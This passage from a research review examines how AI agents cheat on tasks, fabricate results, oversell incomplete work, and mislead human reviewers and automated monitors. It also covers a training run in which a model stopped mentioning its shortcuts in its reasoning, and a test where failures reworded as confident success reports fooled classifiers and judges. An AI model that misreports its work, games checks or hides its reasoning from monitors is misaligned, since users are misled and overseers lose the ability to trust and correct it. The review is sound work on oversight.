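In April 2026, Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that within a year this behaviour would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer be one of the top few obstacles to using AI, and a 45% chance that it would be virtually eliminated. Greenblatt was more confident that models would stop quitting early for no good reason than that they would stop overselling their work. Greenblatt also thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on tasks so hard to check that experts often disagree.

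The forecast applies to tasks that are as hard for the new models as Greenblatt's projects were for Opus 4.5 and 4.6. A newer model could therefore do much better on a fixed benchmark without the forecast coming true.

The year runs until April 2027, and results from the models released so far are mixed. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in June 2026, is the clearest evidence against rapid improvement. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in it than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. OpenAI acknowledges in its system card, as quoted by R&D World, "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results."

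METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert takes. The estimate depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

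METR considers none of these figures a reliable measure of the model's ability. The wording of the tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate may differ in ordinary use.

Claude models look better on some measures. False reports in their training episodes have become rarer since Opus 4.6, but most of that decline came before the latest models. Anthropic still warns developers that Fable 5.2 may stop before the work is done. The behaviour is clearly not close to eliminated, so the 45% forecast now looks too high. The 70% forecast is harder to judge, partly because it would also come true if other problems became bigger obstacles.

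A sharp fall in detected misbehaviour before April wouldn't necessarily mean that models were misbehaving less. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more serious problems. If future models appear to misbehave much less, METR may become more concerned, because those models may have learned to evade detection.

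## What do human reviewers miss, and what helps them?

If training rewards work that satisfies a fallible grader, it may also produce mistakes that human reviewers miss. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two small models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to give answers that people would rate highly, usually by using software that predicts their ratings.

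One model answered questions about a long passage and argued for its answers, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. The other model wrote programs, and ten engineering and computing students had ten minutes to judge each one. They could run the programs and write their own tests. The table gives the share of wrong answers that reviewers accepted.

| Task | What the training rewarded | Before training | After training |
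|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Arguments that people judging this task would believe | 41% | 65% |
| Questions | Answers that chatbot users would prefer | 47% | 70% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 30% | 48% |

The models barely became more accurate, and the reviewers put in at least as much effort as before. On the questions, the reviewers accepted more than half of the wrong answers after training, which is worse than chance.

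Both versions of the question-answering model made up evidence, but the trained version made up more convincing evidence, such as statistics. The trained programming model wrote more tangled code, so reviewers relied on a few simple tests, which the code passed. In one example, its program passed all of the reviewer's tests but 27% of the benchmark's. The untrained model's program failed the first test a reviewer tried, though it passed 58% of the benchmark's tests.

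Wen and colleagues deliberately used a weak reward for programs, because they had found that people wrote only two or three simple tests per program. When they rewarded correctness instead, wrong answers misled reviewers far less often. The experiment shows that training against a weak check can produce errors that the same kind of check misses, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in today's agents, which are much stronger and do longer tasks.

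### People reviewing agents' work

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed the supplied tests in two others. In the remaining two, it passed the tests but contained a "silent" defect. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions.

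Participants easily found the visible failures, and had to get the tests to pass before moving on. But they fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

One task was to add up a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Participants fixed this defect 75% of the time but fixed the defect in another task only 8% of the time.

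| How far the review got | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| All reviews | 71 |
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Almost everyone did some extra checking, but often they only reran an example or asked the agent to "check" its code. Participants who checked a risk specific to the task fixed 26 of 40 defects (65%), while the others fixed 2 of 31 (6%). Skill may explain part of this difference, since advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects and beginners 17%. Experience with AI agents was not associated with better results.

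People also had trouble checking agents' web research. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In one task, the agent had to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. In six runs, it couldn't find the youth price and used an estimate. Only three of the six participants noticed the estimate, and none of those three found the correct answer.

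Participants in the next study judged finished answers using different summaries. They recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a cited explanation, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, so the ranking is tentative. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, but a reasonable process can still include an error, such as a wrong price.

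Reviewers did much better in a study of clinical notes. *For the record*, a review of research on software that drafts such notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% in notes produced by speech recognition. Reviewers may have done better because clinicians often know what the patient said, whereas someone who delegates research doesn't know the answer in advance. Omissions were still hard to notice, because the reviewer had to realise something was absent.

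Often no person reviews an agent's work. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined about 33,600 pull requests that agents had submitted to popular software projects. Only 16% showed any human participation in the review. The rest had no recorded review or only reviews by other agents, although some maintainers may have read the code without commenting.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of incidents involving agents, describes a serious error that nobody caught in time. An agent from Lovable, whose product builds applications from written requests, reversed an access check so that it blocked authorised users and let in everyone else. More than 170 applications went live with this flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records.

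### Rare errors and familiar systems

As agents improve, reviewers see fewer errors, which may make them worse at finding those that remain. People searching for something miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in at most one image in ten. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners are also susceptible.

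People can miss most targets when those targets are extremely rare. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

One possible cause is that attention drifts when there is usually nothing to find. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. It attributes most misses of the rarer targets to wandering attention.

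These experiments used images, whereas reviewing an agent's work usually involves reading and reasoning. Agents' errors are also more common than the targets in some of the professions that worry psychologists. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the prevalence of targets in cancer screening and airport baggage checks well below 1%. The low-prevalence effect could therefore become more important in reviewing agents' work as their error rates fall.

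People can also become complacent about a system they are used to. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people flew a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automated system monitored it for malfunctions. The system's reliability stayed constant at a high or low level for some participants, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants were much worse at noticing the system's failures if its reliability had stayed constant.

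This experiment found that steady performance led to complacency, though the result is often summarised as people checking less when a system is usually right. Competing work also mattered, since participants noticed failures very efficiently when they had nothing to do except monitor the system, however reliable it was. People often use agents so they can do something else in the meantime, which is closer to the condition in which participants did badly.

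A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's recommendation despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
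|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Correct suggestions may have helped the radiologists, which would account for part of the gap. The comparison doesn't show how they would have done with no suggestion. Even so, the most experienced group rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of older research, concludes that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency and that training or instructions don't prevent automation bias.

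Visible failures may temporarily make reviewers less complacent. In the coding study, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed a task correctly in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is only suggestive. If the pattern is real, visible failures helped by reminding people that the agent could be wrong.

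### How many errors get through

The two invented agents compared earlier show how the shift towards plausible errors affects review. Suppose a reviewer checks all 100 results, catches 95% of conspicuous failures and 40% of plausible errors, and never rejects correct work. The 40% is an assumption, close to the 39% that Dissanayake and colleagues observed. In the last column, users have given the better agent harder tasks, so it fails as often as the old one did.

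| | Older agent | Newer agent, same tasks | Newer agent, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| Conspicuous failures | 40 | 4 | 12 |
| Plausible errors | 20 | 16 | 48 |
| Share of failures caught | 77% | 51% | 51% |
| Failures that escape | 14 | 10 | 29 |
| Share of accepted work that is wrong | 26% | 11% | 42% |

The share of failures a reviewer catches is a poor measure of how safe it is to rely on reviewed work. On the same tasks, the reviewer catches a much smaller share of the newer agent's failures, but fewer failures get past review and the accepted work is more reliable. On the harder tasks, the reviewer catches the same 51% of failures, but about three times as many get past review.

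The number that escape is

escaped failures = 0.05 × conspicuous failures + 0.60 × plausible errors

Plausible errors account for nearly all of the total, so the outcome depends mainly on how many the agent makes and how many the reviewer catches. On the harder tasks, the reviewer would have to catch about 91% of plausible errors to bring the share of accepted work that is wrong back to 11%. Participants with task-specific checks caught 65%, which would still leave 30% of the accepted work wrong.

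The newer agent's advantage on the original tasks is more robust, but it would disappear if reviewers relaxed so much that they caught only about 14% of its plausible errors. As many failures would then escape as with the older agent. The catch rate could also fall that low if reviewers didn't look at most of the work. A reviewer who examines only 16% of the results and catches 40% of the plausible errors in them will catch about 6% of plausible errors overall.

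The calculation treats every error as equally harmful. Users who give an agent harder tasks may also give it more important ones, and harm could then grow faster than the number of errors. But a team may reasonably accept many errors in a first draft that someone will rewrite anyway.

### Replies that the user can't understand

Users have to understand an agent's report before they can judge it. In *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) examined 480 replies from eight models working on research and business projects. They counted a reply as unusable if it relied on information the user had never seen, didn't answer the request, or was in the wrong language. By this standard, 54% of the replies were unusable.

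A language model checked each reply, from the user's position, for anything it couldn't interpret. On a separate set of 300 replies, its verdict matched the majority of five human annotators 82% of the time. Individual annotators agreed with the others about as often, so the overall rate is probably roughly right, although single verdicts are often debatable.

| Rounds of tool use before the reply | Unusable replies |
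|---|---|
| None | 48% |
| One or two | 40% |
| Three or more | 70% |

Agents name their test runs, settings and sources as they work, then use those names in the reply. In one reply, Claude Opus 5 referred to a finding from "R07", a paper's number in an index the user couldn't see. Of the unusable replies, 46% pointed to material the user hadn't seen, 42% contained a label the agent had invented, and more than a quarter didn't answer the request.

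The requests were scripted, so the simulated user couldn't ask what "R07" meant. A real user could ask, but that would take time the agent was supposed to save. Users usually notice when they don't understand a reply, but they may miss an error in the part they couldn't follow.

A clear reply can still be dishonest. GPT-5.6 Sol had the fewest unusable replies, at 30%, and Opus 5 had the most, at 82%, but in the folder reviews described earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol was much more likely than Opus 5 to mislead the user about an incomplete review. The tasks were different, but a user who judged honesty by clarity would probably have trusted the less honest model more.

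### What helps

A reviewer who checks the end state before reading the agent's report should be less influenced by the report. In the faulty lamp example, the shop would work out the $54 refund and look in its database before reading that "$60 has been processed". The mammogram experiment suggests why this could help, but it didn't test the order of checking. The effort required depends on the error, since a missing refund is easier to spot than a wrong amount. In open-ended research, working out the answer independently could mean doing the whole task again.

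Checking the result with task-specific tests takes less effort, and the coding study provides moderate evidence that it helps. The reviewer asks what could go wrong in this particular task and tries that case, which takes time and some expertise. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes per task when they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it.

Asking the agent directly whether it carried out every instruction takes almost no effort. This usually worked for Greenblatt with Opus 4.5, but that is one person's experience with one model. A specific question, such as which files the agent didn't open, is probably better than a general request to check the work, which rarely helped in the coding study. If the agent admits it skipped something, the user can act on that, but a reassuring answer is much weaker evidence because the agent may be repeating its original mistake.

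Users can also ask for evidence for each claim. Jiang and colleagues added a message that told the agent to answer the request first, define unfamiliar names and say where the user could check the evidence. At the points they tested, the share of unusable replies fell from 52% to 43%, and the average number of errors and omissions per reply fell from 1.41 to 1.07. Telling the agent only that the user hadn't seen its work made no clear difference. Having a second model rewrite the reply lowered the unusable share further, to 36%, but required one extra call to a model.

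However, evidence can make a wrong answer more convincing. In their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave participants a checklist linked to the relevant parts of the transcript. If the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the checklist showed it with a green tick. Participants correctly rejected answers about 40 seconds faster with the checklist than with the ordinary display, but the published averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either one. When participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the checklist, compared with 3.6 with the ordinary display.

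Evidence is therefore most useful when it comes from outside the agent's own account and the reviewer examines it. A database record of the refund is independent of that account, unlike the agent's statement that it checked the database. Examining the record matters because even a genuine one may not support the claim. Five times in the coding study, participants produced evidence of a defect without recognising what it meant.

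Random sampling helps with errors that give nobody a reason to look. Some participants in the web study checked an answer only if something in it seemed unlikely, and a plausible error is unlikely to prompt such a check. If a proportion *e* of results is wrong, the chance that a random sample of *n* results includes at least one error is

1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ

On the original tasks, about 17% of the newer agent's results that look finished are wrong, so a sample of 20 has a 97% chance of including at least one error. If only 1% were wrong, the chance would be 18%, and a reviewer would need to sample about 300 results to raise it to 95%. Reviewers also need to check each sampled result carefully, because a reviewer who misses most plausible errors will underestimate how common they are.

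A team can use random sampling to judge how far to trust an agent, but most individual errors will go unfound. Reviewers who check one result in five will find only about a fifth of the errors, even if they miss nothing in the results they check. Sampling keeps the workload manageable for routine work, but it is inadequate where a single error could be disastrous.

A team could also plant known errors and tell reviewers which ones they missed. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets in visual searches, including slowing them down and having them work in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, but they also increased false alarms.

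Feedback may have helped participants in the coding study. After they saw the results of their first three tasks, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. More of their checks produced evidence of the defect, and they were better at recognising it, though they didn't check more often. Practice may explain some of the improvement. Planted errors take time to prepare, and someone has to make sure they never reach a customer.

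Giving the agent smaller tasks should make each result easier to check and limit how far an error can spread. Jiang and colleagues found fewer unusable replies after one or two rounds of tool use than after three or more, but the requests that needed more rounds may have been harder to report on. Even though each task in the coding study involved a single function, participants missed most of the silent defects.

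Smaller units also give people a chance to intervene before the agent finishes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs alone can't reliably catch agents' errors and that people need to supervise the agent while it works. But frequent interruptions remove much of the benefit of delegating, and approving each step can become a habit. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees said that even a long exchange could be mindless if it consisted of replies like "yes" and "no".

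Pausing the work only helps if the agent responds to what the reviewer says. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* examined incidents in which someone recognised a problem but couldn't regain control. In 25 of the 42 incidents where the agent had relatively little autonomy, the user objected and the agent carried on or made things worse. The shop could therefore have its software block actions that are hard to undo, such as sending a refund, until a person approves them, though this would delay the customer.

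## Which automated monitors catch these failures?

People can review only a small part of what agents produce, so companies also use automated monitors, which check every run and flag the suspicious ones. A monitor can catch only failures that leave evidence in the material it checks.

| What the monitor reads | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Surface signals, such as errors, timeouts and repeated calls | Crashes, loops and malformed calls | A run that ends normally with the wrong result |
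| The final report | Admitted failures and requests the agent didn't answer | Faults that don't affect the report |
| The transcript | Skipped steps and claims that don't match the agent's actions | False data that a tool returned in the correct format |
| The end state | Missing or wrong records and code that doesn't work | Broken rules that leave the right records |
| The model's internal activity | Possibly, signs that the model knows its report is false | Mistakes the model hasn't noticed |

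Surface signals are easy to collect and well suited to detecting the failures common in early agents, but they are little help in checking work that looks finished. They gave no warning in any of the 22 incidents that Wu documented.

### One fault, several views

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested different monitors on the same faults. The test used a simulated support desk with a written refund procedure, which included checking eligibility and paying exactly the authorised amount. Mohammadi made 300 faulty runs, 50 for each of six types of fault, by taking correct runs and changing one step in each. Four of the types, including issuing a refund without checking eligibility, left the agent's final reply unchanged.

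| Monitor | Faulty runs flagged | Correct runs flagged | Difference between matched runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight fixed rules applied to the transcript | 67% | 0% | 60 points |
| 14-billion-parameter model, reading the request and reply | 61% | 33% | 16 points |
| The same model, told to check every step | 86% | 0% | 83 points |
| 8-billion-parameter model, told to check every step | 99% | 100% | −1 point |

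The last column compares faulty runs with the correct runs they came from. This comparison matters because the smallest model, for example, flagged almost every faulty run but also every correct one.

The judge that read only the reply had a milder version of the same problem. On the four types of fault that left the reply unchanged, it flagged 34% to 76% of faulty runs, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often because its input was identical. If 5% of all runs were faulty, only about 9% of this judge's flags would be right.

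When the same model checked every step, it flagged all 200 of those faults and none of the 100 correct runs. But it flagged only 9 of the 50 replies in which the agent invented a promise, and eight of those nine contained the same sentence. The fixed rules missed all 50 because they didn't cover the wording of replies.

This was an easy test for a judge that reads transcripts. Each correct run had six steps, the judge was given the procedure, and each faulty run contained a single inserted fault. In the runs with a wrong refund, the reply still gave the authorised amount, so the judge could notice that it differed from the amount paid. Mohammadi found that a real agent usually reports the amount it paid, which removes that clue.

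### Judges and confident language

Advani tested five models as judges on failures that agents had produced themselves in τ²-bench. The judges read roughly 95 false successes and 105 true ones, and rated how confident they were that the agent had completed the task.

Advani measured the results by AUROC, which is the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen bad run a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1.0.

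Each judge reviewed runs under five prompts. The first gave it the whole run, the second left out the run's closing message, the third added a checklist of things to verify, the fourth included only the user's requests and the tool calls and results, and the fifth had the judge go through the run turn by turn. Three judges also received the task specification, including the expected actions, which the agent had never seen.

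| Judge | Whole run | No closing message | Checklist | No agent messages | Turn by turn | Whole run plus specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.54 | – |
| o3-mini | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.51 | – |

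No score reached 0.65, and many were close to what guessing would produce. With only about 200 runs, differences of a few hundredths could easily be due to chance. Adding the specification seems to have helped Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o slightly, compared with giving them only the whole run, but it didn't make either of them a useful monitor.

Advani attributes this to the judges treating confident language as evidence of success. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges rated the likelihood of failure 0.27 to 0.36 higher for runs that ended in phrases such as "I cannot" than for runs that ended in phrases such as "has been processed", whatever the actual outcome. The judges were therefore much better at recognising failures that agents had already admitted.

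This is probably only part of the explanation, because removing the closing message raised Sonnet 4.5's score only from 0.58 to 0.64 and slightly lowered DeepSeek-R1's. Confident statements earlier in the run may also have misled the judges. Or the judges may have been unable to tell whether the agent had done the right thing, which is harder in a long conversation than in Mohammadi's six-step procedure.

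### Simple classifiers

Advani also trained simple text classifiers on runs whose outcome was known. These classifiers count words and pairs of words, such as "has been" or "refund of", and learn which ones tend to appear in false successes. Two of them scored 0.83 and 0.85 on tasks that were not in the training data. A small language model trained for the same purpose did no better. A text classifier takes about a thousandth of a second per run, compared with about four seconds for a judge, so a company could use one to check every run.

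The next table shows the results when people check only the runs a monitor rates most suspicious. The best judge is Sonnet 4.5 without the closing message.

| Runs flagged | False successes the classifier found | Classifier's flags that were correct | False successes the best judge found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 72% | 6% |
| 10% | 72% | 50% | 13% |
| 20% | 89% | 31% | 25% |

About 7% of the runs in the classifier's test were false successes, and the rest were true successes. For every 1,000 runs, a reviewer would check 100 flagged ones and find about 50 false successes. About 20 more would remain among the 900 unflagged runs, a rate of roughly 2%. That is a useful reduction from 7%, but half the flags are false alarms, so the classifier can't safely block or reverse an agent's work by itself.

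The table slightly understates the judge's performance relative to the classifier's. The judge's precision and recall imply that nearly half of the runs in its sample were false successes, so even a perfect judge could have caught only about a fifth of them by flagging 10% of the runs. Adjusting for the classifier's mix of runs raises the judge's recall from 13% to about 16%, still far below the classifier's.

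The classifier's figures are probably optimistic for another reason. They imply an AUROC above 0.9, which matches Advani's easier test, where the same tasks appeared in both the training and test data. On new tasks, the classifier would find fewer false successes for the same number of flags.

The mix of domains also raises the classifier's score. False successes were very rare in telecom, which supplied 44% of the true successes. A monitor that used only whether a run came from telecom would score about 0.71. The mix can't explain the classifier's whole lead over the judges, because the classifier also scored 0.83 on the judges' sample, which balanced the domains.

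A classifier learns the vocabulary of its training data, which limits where a company can use it. Classifiers that Advani trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, averaged 0.66 to 0.69, only slightly better than the best judge. Adding 100 labelled examples of each outcome from the new domain raised the simplest classifier to 0.83 but made the other word-based classifier worse. A classifier trained on runs from 2024 models scored 0.73 on runs from newer models. A company would therefore need to label some of its own runs, and label more as its agents change.

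Rewording also affects the results. Advani took 50 honest failures and had GPT-4o rewrite their closing messages as confident reports of success. This made all 50 false successes, but the classifier labelled only 10 of them as such. The rewriting also changed the verdicts of GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 in 11 of 45 cases each.

Advani reports an even larger lead for classifiers on AppWorld, with an AUROC of 0.95 compared with 0.54 for the best judge. This result is weak evidence about monitoring because every run in the comparison had failed. The classifier learned to separate false successes from honest failures, a distinction already recorded in the agent's status. The judges had to decide whether the agent had completed its task. The right answer was always no, so a perfect judge would have given every run the same answer and scored 0.5.

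### Newer judges

Advani's judges date from 2024 and 2025. Tests with newer judges use different tasks and measures, so they show only roughly whether judges have improved.

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna as a judge of transcripts from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks. For each task, the judge compared five runs and chose the one it rated best. On the 36 tasks where some runs had passed and others had failed, it chose a passing run 24 times.

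The judge had difficulty telling the runs apart. It scored 77% of them between 0.45 and 0.55, so tiny differences often decided which run it chose. In an earlier test of the same scoring method, DeepSeek V4 Flash chose a passing run on about 28 of the 36 tasks. That test used the probabilities the model assigned to its possible answers, so the way a developer extracts a score may matter as much as the choice of model.

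*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) examined why judges accept failed runs by phone agents. Some judges accepted a screen that merely resembled the right one. Others overlooked an unfinished part of the task or a condition such as "cheapest" or "nearest". A hurried person might miss much the same plausible errors.

In that study, GPT-5-mini accepted 23.3% of failed runs by agents from its own model family and 8.7% of failed runs by other agents. Other judges also found the first group harder to judge, and adjusting for this reduced the difference to about 2 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. With the simplest judging method, the adjusted difference was 11 points, which is weak evidence that a model is more lenient with agents from its own family. Even without such leniency, a judge may miss errors that both it and the agent tend to make.

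### AI reviewers and other agents' write-ups

Many developers ask a second agent to review the first agent's work. Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research also describes how this can go wrong, but it is based on one user's experience and gives no error rates.

Greenblatt found that a separate reviewer gave a reasonable picture of fairly simple work if instructed to be critical and not to trust existing descriptions. On harder projects, the first agent's write-up sometimes convinced the reviewer that the agent had achieved something it hadn't. This occasionally happened even when Greenblatt had told the reviewer to look for the exact kind of cheating that occurred. Without such instructions, reviewers were much more likely to miss the cheating.

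Reviewers also accepted weak excuses. When a reviewer pointed out a missing part, the first agent might call it future work or a documented limitation, or claim that it had run out of time when there was no deadline. Agents that started their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to milder reviews.

Greenblatt also noticed that reviewers' ratings could be poorly related to real progress. Runs that cheated and exaggerated looked better to reviewers despite achieving less. A developer who generates several attempts and keeps the highest-rated could therefore select the most misleading attempt.

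These observations fit Advani's finding that confident language misleads judges. They also suggest two easy precautions. The developer can write the reviewer's instructions and withhold the first agent's write-up until the reviewer has examined the work.

### Linking claims to evidence

Smyth and colleagues gave their judge a list of opened files to compare with the report. Several recent systems try to collect this kind of evidence for every claim.

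*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes software that turns a coding agent's session into a graph. The lowest layer holds the messages, tool calls and results exactly as the software recorded them. A model then groups these records into units of work, such as a command and its output, and those units into phases, such as inspecting data or validating a result.

The model also adds labelled links to show, for example, that a command used a file or produced a table, that a test checked a change, or that a result supports a claim. A reviewer can start from a sentence in the final report and follow the links back to the original output.

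In one example, GPT-5.5 added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The function passed its tests, but the agent then found that it mishandled missing nodes, fixed the problem and ran another test. In its final report, the agent mentioned one passing test run. The graph showed which part of the function each test had checked, so a reviewer could see how much the agent's claim covered.

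Kim and colleagues don't measure how many false claims LEDGER exposes. The model that builds the graph can also link a claim to the wrong evidence, so they keep the original records available and describe the graph as an aid to human review.

*VeriGraph* (2026) uses a similar graph for data analysis, but the agent builds it while working. The graph links raw data to calculations, calculations to simple claims, and simple claims to broader conclusions.

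*Bounded Loops* (2026) describes a scaffold that marks a run as done only when a log contains a passing check for every step. An agent can't finish by simply claiming success, because nothing it writes about its own progress affects whether the run is marked as done. Anyone who has the log can confirm the result later without repeating the work. However, a weak check can still pass bad work.

In the faulty lamp example, these links would reveal if the agent reported a refund it never made, but not if it refunded the wrong amount, $60, and reported that accurately. To catch that error, the monitor must also use the shop's coupon rule to calculate the correct refund.

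### Testing the end state

Benchmarks can compare an end state with a known correct one, but a company usually doesn't have one for a new task. Sun and colleagues' Agent-as-a-Verifier is designed to derive the requirements from the request and then test the delivered work against them.

It divides the job among six roles, each played by a language model. One lists the agent's claims. Another writes the requirements for the final result without seeing the agent's report or work, so that the agent can't replace the task with an easier one. A third looks for requirements that are missing or too strict. The remaining roles propose tests, run them and review the evidence.

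An ordinary program then combines the results and labels the work verified, supported, partly verified, unverified or refuted. A test that crashes never counts in the agent's favour, and evidence from the transcript alone isn't enough to verify the final result.

In one task, this exposed a false claim. The agent had to write a function that finds the dominant eigenvalue and eigenvector of a matrix *A*, a square grid of numbers. These are a number λ and a list of numbers *v* for which *Av* = λ*v*, where λ has the largest possible magnitude. The function had to be faster than a standard routine and satisfy this equation within a small tolerance. The agent's function passed the benchmark.

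1. The verifier took the requirement from the task's wording. The equation had to hold for every permitted matrix, not just for typical ones.
2. It ran the agent's function on 4,083 inputs and found one that failed, a 2 × 2 matrix whose entries ranged from less than 1 to more than 10²³ in magnitude.
3. For a matrix with *a* and *b* in its top row, the agent's shortcut calculated *v* as (*b*, λ − *a*). The computer had rounded λ to exactly the same number as *a*, so the second entry of *v* became zero.
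4. The second entry of *Av* was then about 0.53, while the second entry of λ*v* was 0. The two sides of the equation didn't match.
5. The verifier confirmed that the standard routine handled the same matrix correctly. It stored the matrix and both results so that anyone could repeat the test, and marked the work as refuted.

The benchmark had missed the error because its correctness tests used only one ordinary random matrix of each size. Its speed test used many more matrices but didn't check the answers. The agent had kept the faulty shortcut even though its own testing had revealed a similar failure.

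Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking. It could also be an ordinary numerical bug, since few users would enter such an extreme matrix. Either way, a developer can rerun the test and decide whether the failure matters, which isn't possible with a judge's score of 0.52.

On the 36 tasks with mixed results, the verifier ranked a passing run first 30 times, compared with 24 for the transcript judge using the same model. This probably overstates the verifier's advantage. It can give only a few different verdicts, so runs can tie for first place, and Sun and colleagues count a tie as correct if any of the tied runs passed.

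The six misses show how checks of this kind go wrong. In two, the verifier approved a failed run because its tests relied on files the agent had produced, so it was partly checking the agent's work against itself. In another two, it read a requirement too literally and rejected the only run that had passed. In the last two, it couldn't run the necessary test at all.

The verifier can also check claims while the agent is still working and return any counterexamples it finds.

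| Benchmark | Tasks | Solved by the agent alone | Solved with the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 12 | 8 | 11 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 87 | 63 | 73 |
| CyberGym (software vulnerabilities) | 50 | 37 | 45 |

Of the 39 tasks that only one version solved, the version with the verifier solved 30, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But runs with the verifier took about ten times as long, and on two of the benchmarks the scaffold sent the agent back to work if it tried to stop without the verifier's approval. Fu observed that forcing agents to continue can by itself improve their work. A fair test would also give the agent without the verifier the extra time and make it continue when it tries to stop.

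Testing a run's end state takes too many resources to do for every routine message. It would take fewer to have a classifier select suspicious runs and test only those, plus some chosen at random because the classifier will miss some failures. For a narrow task such as a refund, a short database query may be light enough to run every time.

### Written reasoning and internal activity

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can search it for signs of cheating or unfinished work. This works only if the reasoning keeps mentioning these problems, and training can make the model leave them out.

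*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The details come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

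A monitor that searched the model's reasoning would have shown a large improvement while the behaviour got somewhat worse. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, every 100 at the start became 126 at the end, and the number not mentioned in the reasoning rose from about 11 to about 46.

In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, although the run was small and wasn't part of any model Google released. Google uses the result to explain why it avoids penalising what models write in their reasoning.

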